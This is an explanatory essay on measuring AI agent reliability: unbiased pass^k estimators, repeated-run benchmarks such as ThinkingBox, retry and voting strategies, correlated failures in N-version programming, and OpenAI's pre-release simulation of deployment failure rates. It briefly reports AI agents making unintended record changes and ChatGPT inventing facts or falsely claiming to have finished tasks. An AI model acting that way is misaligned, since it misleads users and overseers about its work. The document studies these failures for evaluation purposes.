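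Nobody knows θ, so the tester runs the task n times and counts c successes. Pick any k of the n runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that all k succeed is θᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to pick them, and C(c, k) of these contain only successes, so the share of picks with no failure is

C(c, k)/C(n, k).

Each possible pick has probability θᵏ of containing only successes. This share is an average over all the picks, so its expected value is also θᵏ, which makes it an unbiased estimator of θᵏ. The tester calculates the share for each task and then averages over tasks. For a task with eight successes in ten runs and k = 3, the share is 56/120, or 47 per cent.

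The obvious shortcut, (c/n)ᵏ, gives 51 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this estimate is too high on average because it in effect draws runs with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. For k = 2 the average excess is θ(1 − θ)/n. For a task that succeeds half the time, the estimate from five runs averages 30 per cent, although the true chance of two successes in a row is 25 per cent. The unbiased formula requires at least k runs of every task, and it gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes.

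Either estimate describes future attempts only if attempts at the same task are independent and have the same chance of success, and the agent's configuration stays fixed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states these conditions.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Consider an agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90 per cent. If someone picks a task at random and runs it ten times, the chance that every run succeeds is

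(1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 = 55 per cent.

Raising the average to the tenth power gives 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. This matches the true figure only if every task has the same θ. Otherwise the true figure is higher, because the model keeps succeeding on the easy tasks however many times they are repeated. For 100 runs, the true figure is still 50 per cent, while 0.9¹⁰⁰ is 0.003 per cent.

The 55 per cent chance of ten successes in a row applies to a user who repeats one task, such as producing the same weekly report. A user who brings a new, randomly chosen task each time has a 90 per cent chance of success on each, so the chance of ten in a row is 35 per cent. For someone with five tasks who runs each twice, it is 37 per cent. All three users average one failure in ten runs.

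If a user repeats the same task and it succeeds ten times, it is probably one of the tasks that always work, and the chance that the next run succeeds rises from 90 to 98 per cent. A user who brings a new task each time learns nothing about the next one from earlier successes, so the chance stays at 90 per cent.

For the billing assistant, the difference affects how many customers get wrong answers and how many each of them gets. If it always fails on one kind of question in 5,000, and each customer repeats one question every month for a year, one customer in 5,000 gets 12 wrong answers. If the same number of failures is spread evenly over all questions, about one customer in 420 gets a wrong answer, and nearly always just one. The company could find and repair the first problem, but in the second case there is no particular kind of question to repair.

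### Agents with similar averages and different repeat records

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. The benchmark, ThinkingBox, first appeared in August 2026. Another language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the tested model left the company's records in the right state. The table shows five of the models.

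| Model | Average success on one run (pass@1) | At least one success in 20 runs (pass@20) | Tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 per cent | 79.1 per cent | 47.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 per cent | 91.1 per cent | 25.2 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 per cent | 71.0 per cent | 45.6 per cent |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 per cent | 93.9 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 per cent | 89.4 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

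GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra had mixed results over 20 runs on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra failed every run of 147 tasks and succeeded on all 20 runs of 231, whereas raising either model's average to the twentieth power would predict 20 successes in a row about 0.002 per cent of the time. A company could find out which tasks GPT-6 Astra handles and give it only those, but Kimi-K3 handles few tasks dependably, even though it sometimes succeeds at nearly all of them.

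The last column is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. Li and colleagues report higher figures for most models, including 46.89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.60 per cent for Kimi-K3, because they use the shortcut (c/n)ᵏ. They chose it because it separates weak models better, since a task with 19 successes in 20 then counts as 0.36 instead of zero. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53 per cent, matches its share of tasks with 20 successes, so it seems to be the unbiased estimate instead. If so, their published figures understate its lead over GPT-6 Astra.

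Twenty successes show, with 95% confidence, only that a task fails less than 14 per cent of the time. Some recorded failures may also not be the agent's fault. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs, and one such error removes a task from the last column. The simulated customer also varies its wording from run to run and sometimes invents facts. Most of the failures are not serious accidents, though 43 per cent of failed runs in a wider sample left some extra, unintended change in the records.

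Even a comparison of average scores can depend on which run is reported. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which found that single-run scores on a well-known set of programming tasks varied by up to 6 percentage points. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues also tested five agents on 108 professional tasks, and between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and failure over five runs.

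### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out others with known errors. Their overall reliability score averages measures of how consistently the agent behaves, how well it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but they found only small improvements in reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

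Part of the score is outcome consistency, which for a task with an observed success share s is

(2s − 1)².

Outcome consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds on exactly half the runs. An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. After the correction, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers run. These scores describe the observed runs and slightly overestimate future consistency. For example, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing on each run will score 0.2 on average over five runs, rather than 0.

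Consistent failure also raises the score. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on only 17 per cent of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. Weak agents therefore start with a high score and have less room to improve. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 17 to 80 per cent, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. Reliability still lags, but by much less, when both are measured by their shortfall from a perfect score, which falls by about half for reliability and about three quarters for accuracy.

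In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give several reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Unpredictable failures might also stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, which the researchers take to mean 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. And if the trend continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in three years, although the researchers expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99.

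The ThinkingBox results are less discouraging about recent models. They suggest that repeated success can improve quickly and does not simply follow the average. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all 20 runs of 70 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 241. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but succeeded on every run of almost twice as many tasks. Progress was not steady, since GPT-5.6-sol, released between those two, succeeded on every run of only 82 tasks.

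### More tasks or more runs of each task

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating each task more often. Milletarì and Kundu set out how each choice affects the precision of the average success rate. With M randomly chosen tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

(τ² + v/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of θ between tasks and v is the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance between runs of the same task. More tasks reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second.

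In one worked example, 20 simulated tasks with 20 runs each had an average success rate of 48 per cent. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

If the total number of runs, B = MN, is fixed, the variance becomes (Nτ² + v)/B, which is smallest when N = 1. The best way to estimate the average is therefore to run as many different tasks as possible once each, provided that new tasks cost nothing. For the agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the rest, τ² is 0.01 and v is 0.08. Running 3,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and running 150 tasks 20 times each gives 1.0.

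New tasks usually do cost something, because someone has to write them and define success. If preparing a task costs as much as a runs, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

N = √(a · v/τ²).

With a = 10, the best number of runs for this agent is about nine. If θ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks would differ much more from each other, and four or five runs would be best.

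The case for more tasks is stronger when failures are rare, because repeating a conversation cannot reveal a problem that the conversation does not contain. The assistant described earlier mishandles every bill that spans a tariff change, and such a bill comes up in one conversation in 5,000. A test of 3,000 different conversations has a 45 per cent chance of including at least one. A test of 150 conversations with 20 runs each also takes 3,000 runs, but has only a 3 per cent chance.

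Some repeats are still useful. Two runs per task are enough to estimate how much θ varies between tasks, because the share of tasks on which both runs succeed estimates the average of θ². The billing company could run all 3,000 conversations once and repeat a random 200 of them. It should also rerun any conversation that fails, say 20 times. Failures on all 20 reruns would point to a fixed weakness, whereas 20 successes would suggest that the original failure was due to chance. The company should use only the reruns to estimate θ for that conversation, because it chose the conversation for having failed.

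Repeated runs can also show whether a developer has made a model more dependable or able to do new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks similar to those in ThinkingBox. The average success rate rose from 52 to 61 per cent, and the model more often succeeded on every run of a task. But the chance of at least one success in 5 or 20 runs did not change significantly. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do, and had added few new ones. The model also got worse at some tasks. In the banking-support domain, its observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

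### When retrying helps

Pass@k gives the success rate of a system that tries k times only if something can recognise a successful attempt, though people sometimes use it that way regardless. A programmer with good automated tests can run an agent repeatedly and keep the first program that passes. A customer who receives 20 different explanations of a bill has no such test, and picking one at random is no better than asking once.

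Most real checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and also accepts a share m of the wrong ones, and the agent retries until the check accepts something. The accepted result is then correct with probability

θ/(θ + (1 − θ)m).

In a sample of almost 80,000 failed ThinkingBox runs, Li and colleagues found that 67 per cent ended normally, included an action that changed the records, and showed no error in the last tool response. A check that relied on these signs would wrongly pass those runs (m = 0.67). If an agent gets a task right 57 per cent of the time, retrying with this check would raise the success rate to only 66 per cent, however many retries were allowed, whereas a perfect check would bring it close to 100 per cent.

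Retrying also works badly when the cause of the failure persists. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times, telling them only that they had failed. GPT-5's success rate rose from 58 to 65 per cent. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, six attempts would have raised the rate to 99 per cent. When a simulated user instead explained what was wrong, the rate reached 73 per cent. That user could see information from the benchmark's checks, so real users may be less helpful.

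When a model always gets a question wrong, retrying can be worse than handing the question to a human. Suppose the billing assistant has 50 serious failures a month, all on questions it always gets wrong, and the judge catches 60 per cent of wrong answers before the customer sees them. If the company hands every flagged case to a human, 20 wrong answers get through. If the assistant first retries the 30 flagged cases, it gets them all wrong again and the judge misses another 12, so 32 get through, assuming that the judge's two verdicts are independent. If the failures happen by chance instead, the second attempt will almost always be right, so about 20 get through either way and retrying saves the human's time.

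A majority vote over several runs needs no judge, but it helps only on questions the model usually gets right. With three runs and answers that are either right or wrong, a success rate of 80 per cent rises to 90, while a rate of 40 per cent falls to 35. Voting among different models works better only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

Retries can also do harm when an agent acts on real records. ThinkingBox restores the database before every attempt, but in a real account, a second attempt at a refund starts from whatever the first one did and may pay the customer twice. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If one attempt in 100 changes the wrong record, 20 attempts have an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once, even if the last one completes the task correctly. A company using retries for such work needs to run each attempt on a copy of the records and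 apply only the changes that pass the check.

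## Separately built models that fail on the same inputs

A company that doesn't trust any one model could put every billing question to three models from different developers and send the customer whatever answer at least two of them give. If each model fails seriously in one conversation in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two models fail together with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

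or about three in a million. The company would then expect one or two serious failures a month instead of 500. Each model would need only a modest record of its own to support this claim.

Software engineers call the method N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all of them run on each input, and a voter passes on the majority's output. The idea came from hardware, where redundancy works because copies of a part usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this success does not automatically carry over to design mistakes. N programs cost about N times as much as one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, which has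 prompted people to try the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

By the 1980s, supporters of the method had drawn several conclusions from the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They held that developers could test programs by comparing their outputs instead of working out the right answers, and that each program could be less reliable than one that had to work alone. Someone had also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

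Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. It also had to pass 200 random tests, a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

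Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on substantially more inputs than would be expected if their failures were independent, and some inputs caused eight programs to fail. In a questionnaire, the students had also given surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

Avizienis and several former students objected that better development practice would have kept the failures independent, and cited their own experiments. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a conjecture and needed evidence. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture, since failures can coincide even if the teams never influence each other.

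### Why separate work does not make failures independent

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development method might produce. The difficulty function q(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. The average of q(x) over the operational profile is μ, the expected failure probability of a randomly drawn program.

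Now draw two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability q(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability q(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of q² = μ² + Var(q),

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Independence would give μ² alone. A variance cannot be negative, so two programs built by the same method fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally difficult.

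Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. The average failure probability μ is then 0.001, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. If one program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program's chance of failure is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. This happens even when the teams work separately, because the same inputs are hard for both programs.

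The effect on a vote depends on how the difficulty is spread across questions. The table assumes that three models each fail 500 times in the billing company's 500,000 monthly conversations, and that models give the same wrong answer when they fail on the same question.

| Where the difficulty lies | Two given models fail together, per month | Vote of three fails, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Spread equally over all inputs | 0.5 | 1.5 |
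| 1 input in 100, difficulty 10 per cent | 50 | 140 |
| 1 input in 500, difficulty 50 per cent | 250 | 500 |
| 1 input in 800, difficulty 80 per cent | 400 | 560 |
| 1 input in 1,000, difficulty 100 per cent | 500 | 500 |

As with repeated runs of one model, a vote helps only on inputs that models usually answer correctly. With a very large number of models, a difficulty of 10 per cent would lead to no failures, but a difficulty of 80 per cent would lead to 625 a month because the majority would be wrong on every hard input.

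The result is an average over all pairs of programs the method might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Two programs could have no failures in common.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs built by different methods. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, set out their model and apply its reasoning to neural networks. If methods A and B have difficulty functions q_A and q_B, a program from each fails on input x with probability q_A(x) · q_B(x), and the average over inputs is

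P(both fail) = μ_A · μ_B + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Using two different methods does not guarantee that the programs will fail independently. Suppose again that 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each program, with a difficulty of 0.1. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the programs fail together 50 times as often as independence predicts, even though most people would call two such methods quite different. The programs match independence only when 1 per cent of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance. If no inputs are hard for both, the programs never fail together.

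A mixed pair still has an advantage over two programs from the same method. The average of (q_A − q_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square gives

mean of q_A · q_B ≤ ½ (mean of q_A² + mean of q_B²).

So a mixed pair, with one program from A and one from B, fails together no more often than the average for a pair from A and a pair from B. If the developer has no reason to prefer either method, mixing them is the better choice. If A is much better than B, two programs from A may be better than a mixed pair. Rosales and colleagues therefore give three conditions for fewer common failures: the developer has no reason to prefer either method, the design choices are logically unrelated, and the common failures under each choice have different causes.

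Engineers therefore distinguish between letting teams work separately and requiring them to work differently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014), a survey, calls the first random diversity and the second enforced diversity. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B is a strong form of enforced diversity because it has no program that could repeat the software's mistakes. Competing products can also differ enough to be useful. The survey cites studies in which database systems and web servers from different makers shared very few failures. For the billing assistant, a few lines of conventional code that look up an amount are a stronger check on it than a second language model.

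### Shared causes and a voter that can fail

Nobody knows the difficulty function of a real system, so engineers often use the beta-factor model, which is cruder and has one extra number. In this model, a fraction b of each version's failures, called the beta factor, comes from a cause that makes all the versions fail at once, and the rest are independent. A few inputs therefore have a difficulty of 100 per cent, and all the others have the same low difficulty.

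If three billing models each fail in one conversation in 1,000 and b is 10 per cent, the vote fails 50 times a month from the shared cause and about once from coincidences among the other failures. Adding more models would prevent only the coincidental failure. An obvious shared cause for the billing assistant is an outdated policy document that every model reads, because each of them will repeat the same mistake. Tunctürk and colleagues make the general point that copying the last stage of a system cannot correct an error that all the copies receive from an earlier stage.

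They also allow for failures of the voter. If it fails with probability v, and the models' joint failures defeat the vote with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) · Φ,

which is never less than v. In hardware the voter may be a simple comparison of numbers. A voter for billing answers has to decide whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing, which is itself a task for a language model. If it fails in one conversation in 1,000, the three models and their voter together have about 550 failures a month, slightly more than one model alone.

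### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave AI coding agents the same specification that Knight and Leveson had used forty years earlier. They ran 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. No failures occurred in 68 per cent of groups, compared with 56 per cent of single programs.

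Most of the shared failures came from a geometry error. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. This error appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems. The published counts are consistent with a single bug of this kind causing 18 programs to fail on the same 419 inputs.

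A group of three fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the bug. This is true of 31 per cent of groups, while 37.5 per cent of single programs have the bug, so voting reduced the bug's average contribution only from 157 failures to 131. Most of the rest of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program. It failed on 10,469 inputs and so added 218 failures to the average for single programs, but in a group of three the other two members nearly always outvoted it.

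If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average vote would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. It actually failed on 131, which is more than 400 times as many but only a third of the average for single programs. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. That is fair for a developer who has to choose a program blindly. However, a developer with access to the study's reference program could have done better by testing for longer, since about 7,100 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the shared bug, and 27 of the programs needed no vote.

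The experiment covers one small specification, with only one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The large outlier and the shared bug both depend on which programs those combinations happened to produce.

### Shared failures in other tests of AI models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems and discarded any program that failed three basic tests. They counted a program or a vote as successful only if it passed every remaining test for the problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five.

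Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement expected if they failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, it achieved only 27 per cent. Using several programming languages helped less than using several models, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The estimate for independent failures assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

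Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault of relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Two programs that share a fault may therefore seem to fail independently on a small set of tests, even though the fault would make them fail together on other inputs.

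When models vote, it also matters whether those that fail give the same wrong answer. If two models give different wrong answers, they produce no majority, and the system can ask a human. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others did, which tempting options alone do not explain.

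Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies. For two accurate models, these are mostly the hardest questions, or questions whose official answer is mistaken. Nogueira and colleagues instead measured how often programs failed the same tests, and found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Weak models often shared simple mistakes that strong ones avoided. So as models improve, they may fail together on fewer inputs, but give the same wrong answer more often when they do.

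In the largest test of joint failure, Josef Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026). All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent. Any method that passes on one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that chooses which model should answer each question), could therefore be at most 94.8 per cent accurate on these 330 problems.

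With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. The figure is probably too high for the strongest current systems, because Chen left out models that reason at length before answering, and the best model tested solved only 84 per cent of the problems. Mistakes in the official answers or the automatic grading would also be counted as failures by every model.

How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the form of the question. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write out their answers. A panel of model judges marked all 18 wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7 per cent). In a multiple-choice test with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess correctly. Customers do not give the billing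 assistant a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the models would fail on the same customer's question.

### Why pairwise correlation does not determine joint failure

Researchers often describe a group of models by the average correlation between two models' failures. Chen proves that this average is not enough to determine how often all the models fail together. The proof uses three models that are each wrong on half the questions. Any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their failures were independent. The table also includes three fully independent models for comparison.

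| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 12.5 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Case A | 25 per cent | 0 | 75 per cent | 0 | 75 per cent |
| Case B | 0 | 75 per cent | 0 | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |

The correlation between any two models is zero in every row, so looking only at pairs would not reveal how the cases differ. All three models fail together on a quarter of questions in case B but never in case A. The vote's failure rate varies in the opposite direction and is by far the highest in case A.

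The billing examples show the same thing at realistic rates. The first assumes a difficulty of 10 per cent on one input in 100, and the second assumes a beta factor of 10 per cent. In both, two given models fail together about 50 times a month. All three fail together only five times a month in the first example, compared with 50 times in the second. The vote fails 140 times a month in the first example and 51 times in the second.

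Results from pairs of models contain little information about how often a large number of models would all fail on the same input. Let q be an input's difficulty, meaning the probability that a model built by a given method fails on it. The probability that m models built separately by that method all fail is then the mean of qᵐ across inputs, while pairwise results give only the mean of q and the mean of q². As m grows, qᵐ shrinks towards zero for every input with a difficulty below 100 per cent, so the probability that all the models fail approaches the share of inputs on which every model fails.

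Chen compared the 67 models' results with a standard statistical model in which each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every language model and follows a bell curve. Fitted to the pairwise results, the statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1 per cent of problems. The observed rate was 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of language models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 per cent. In random smaller groups, the prediction was accurate for pairs but fell further below the observed rate as the group grew. We would expect this if there are some problems that no language model can solve, because the bell curve includes no impossible questions and its prediction falls towards zero as models are added.

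A company that wants to know how often all its models fail at once therefore has to give them the same questions and count. Data on pairs of models can still help it choose which models to use. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how similarly two models produce text by comparing how well their responses to ordinary chat prompts compress together and separately. Groups of five models that differed on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups. The method needs no labelled data, but the improvement is small.

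### When a vote loses to the best model

A vote can correct its worst members, but it can also overrule its best one. Let p₁ be the failure probability of the best of three models, and p₂ and p₃ those of the others. If failures are independent and wrong answers coincide, the vote beats the best model only if

p₂ · p₃ < p₁ · (1 − p₂ − p₃ + 2p₂p₃).

For rare failures this is close to p₂ · p₃ < p₁. A model that fails on one input in 1,000 could benefit from two partners that each fail on almost 3 per cent of inputs. The failures of real models are dependent, so the partners have to fail much less often than that.

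In Tunctürk and colleagues' study of chemical hazard statements, the other two models were too weak for a three-model majority vote to improve on GPT-5-mini. On pages that list several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in seven of 69, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. Even if the models failed independently, the vote would fail less often than GPT-5-mini alone only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than 7.8 per cent of such pages.

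The actual vote failed in one of the 70 runs. It corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models, so it was far better than either of the weaker models, but GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well. The vote failed when a server error removed Gemini's reply, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement. Because their estimates for the vote and for GPT-5-mini alone overlap, Tunctürk and colleagues conclude only that the vote was not clearly better. They also calculate that a voter with a 5 per cent failure rate would remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini.

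The study's 270 calls covered only nine substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. With seven substances that have several statements, unrelated failures would have a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence of how often these models would fail together on other chemicals.

In larger comparisons, the best single model also tended to beat combinations of models. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models and found that a group's vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than its best member on an easy mix of questions, and 10 points less accurate on a harder set. Rosales and colleagues found that voting was also less accurate than the best member in most of 364 groups of image classifiers, though averaging the classifiers' scores worked better than counting votes. In Nogueira and colleagues'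 study, the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone.

When models are about equally accurate, a vote among them can beat a vote among repeated answers from the best one. Chen compared the two methods. With three answers per vote, the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and higher in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

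These comparisons assume that someone knows which model is best. For rare failures, the billing company usually doesn't, because models with different failure rates can all pass 3,000 tests. A vote then protects the company against choosing the worse model, and both the hazard study and the coding-agent experiment show that this protection can be valuable. Les Hatton argued similarly in 1997 that several versions of a conventional program are likely to be more reliable than one good version. Critics replied that his argument depends on the vote's advantage growing as the individual versions improve, and that earlier experiments gave reason to doubt this. The advantage will shrink if better development removes the easy failures but leaves the inputs on which every version fails.

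### Claims about several models together

Multiplying test results is the weakest way to use several models. Suppose two billing models each pass the same 3,000 conversations. Each then has an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate, and multiplying the bounds gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million. That figure assumes the models fail independently. Without that assumption, 3,000 conversations with no joint failure support only an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the joint failure rate.

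Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the failure rates aviation requires. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours takes as much joint testing as showing that a single program meets the same target. For less strict targets, such as one joint failure in 10,000 conversations, the company can measure joint failures directly, with as many tests as a single model would need.

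Disagreement between two models can also serve as an alarm, without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long, because the crew could fly and land safely without it. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

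The billing company could likewise hand a conversation to a human whenever its two models disagree. If one question in 100 has a difficulty of 10 per cent, exactly one model fails in about 900 conversations a month. Staff would receive these, along with any conversations wrongly flagged as disagreements. At most 50 serious failures a month would still reach customers, compared with 140 for a vote among three models and 500 for one model alone. If the two models failed independently, we would expect only one every two months.

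## A comparison of predicted and observed failure rates in ChatGPT

A developer can check whether test results carry over to real use by forecasting failure rates before a release and counting failures afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. The researchers work for OpenAI and used its private data, so outsiders cannot check their counts.

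### How the simulation works

Before OpenAI releases a new model, it picks random user messages from recent conversations with the old one. It cuts each conversation off after that message and has the new model write the next reply. A model that OpenAI calls a grader checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

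The study uses the same grader before and after the release, so the comparison cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented facts both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate. The study therefore tests forecasts of how often the grader will flag something.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Failure rates could differ in those groups.

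The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Some users deliberately ask for forbidden content, so not all of the failures are accidental, but the comparison still shows whether rates measured on old conversations hold in new ones.

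For the three older models, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 failed on 29 per cent of the harassment prompts but in only 0.07 per cent of its replies to real users. Challenging Prompts was less accurate than the simulation at predicting whether a new model would fail more or less often than the last one. Among 13 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts for seven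 (54 per cent).

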